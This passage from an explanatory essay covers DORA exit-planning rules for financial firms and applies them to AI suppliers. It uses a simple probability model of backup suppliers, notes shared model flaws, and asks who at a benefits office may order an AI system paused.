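The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a technology supplier before they sign a contract with it. They must assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace. If the service supports critical work, they also need a documented and tested plan for moving it to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting the business or harming clients. The contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during an adequate transition period.

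The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) also requires an exit plan for each contract, with a realistic schedule that fits the contract's notice terms. By that standard, an office that needs two years to leave should not sign a contract that gives it 60 days. Firms must also keep enough expertise in-house to oversee the supplier, and name the senior manager or role responsible for monitoring the contract.

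There is little evidence yet on how well these plans work. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), and two thirds of them caused clients little or no disruption. The law firm Pillsbury reports that dependence on third parties drove nearly a third of the incidents. These figures cover interruptions, most of which presumably ended once the fault was fixed, so they don't show whether a bank could leave a supplier for good. Supervisors may soon know more. According to KPMG, they increasingly use inspections to check whether such arrangements, including exit strategies, work in practice.

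The transition period requires the supplier to continue its service, but a government can forbid this, as the American government in effect did to Anthropic in June 2026. A bank can also satisfy much of DORA by lining up a second AI supplier, even if none of its staff could do the work themselves.

### What a second supplier can't protect against

A second supplier is worth having, and a customer can keep the connection in working order by sending it a small share of the real work. It protects against the failure of one company. Suppose that in any month each supplier has an independent 1% chance of being unavailable throughout, and that there is a 0.2% chance of something that rules out every AI model for the task. With *n* suppliers:

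chance of having no usable AI ≈ 0.2% + (1%)ⁿ

This comes to 1.2% with one supplier, 0.21% with two and 0.20% with three, so adding a second supplier removes most of the risk and adding a third removes almost none of the rest. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever some causes affect every supplier.

Backup AI suppliers may not help if their models share a flaw. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and some train them on each other's outputs, so a trick that fools one model may fool several. The other main case is a decision to stop using AI for the task at all. If a court ruled that only a person may refuse a benefit claim, a benefits office would need people to review every refusal, even if it had contracts with five suppliers.

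### Who may order a stop

The exit plan should specify who can switch the system off and for how long. At a capacity of 60, the benefits office has a buffer of five days, so a duty manager could safely be allowed to pause the AI for up to three days. A longer stop would need the director's approval, and a permanent one would follow the two-year schedule unless the AI was doing more harm than the delays would. Claimants also need some power, since they suffer from the system's mistakes and can't use another provider. An independent ombudsman could be allowed to order a short pause on their behalf or to make the director justify continuing.

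If several people can each order a pause, the most worried of them will sometimes order one needlessly. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but here it does little harm, because a needless pause delays 40 claims a day and the office can restart the AI the next morning.

The order also has to cover the backup. Many customers set up their software to send requests to a second supplier whenever the first stops answering. A manager who switches off one model because it wrongly rejects disabled claimants could find a week later that another model has been wrongly rejecting them instead.
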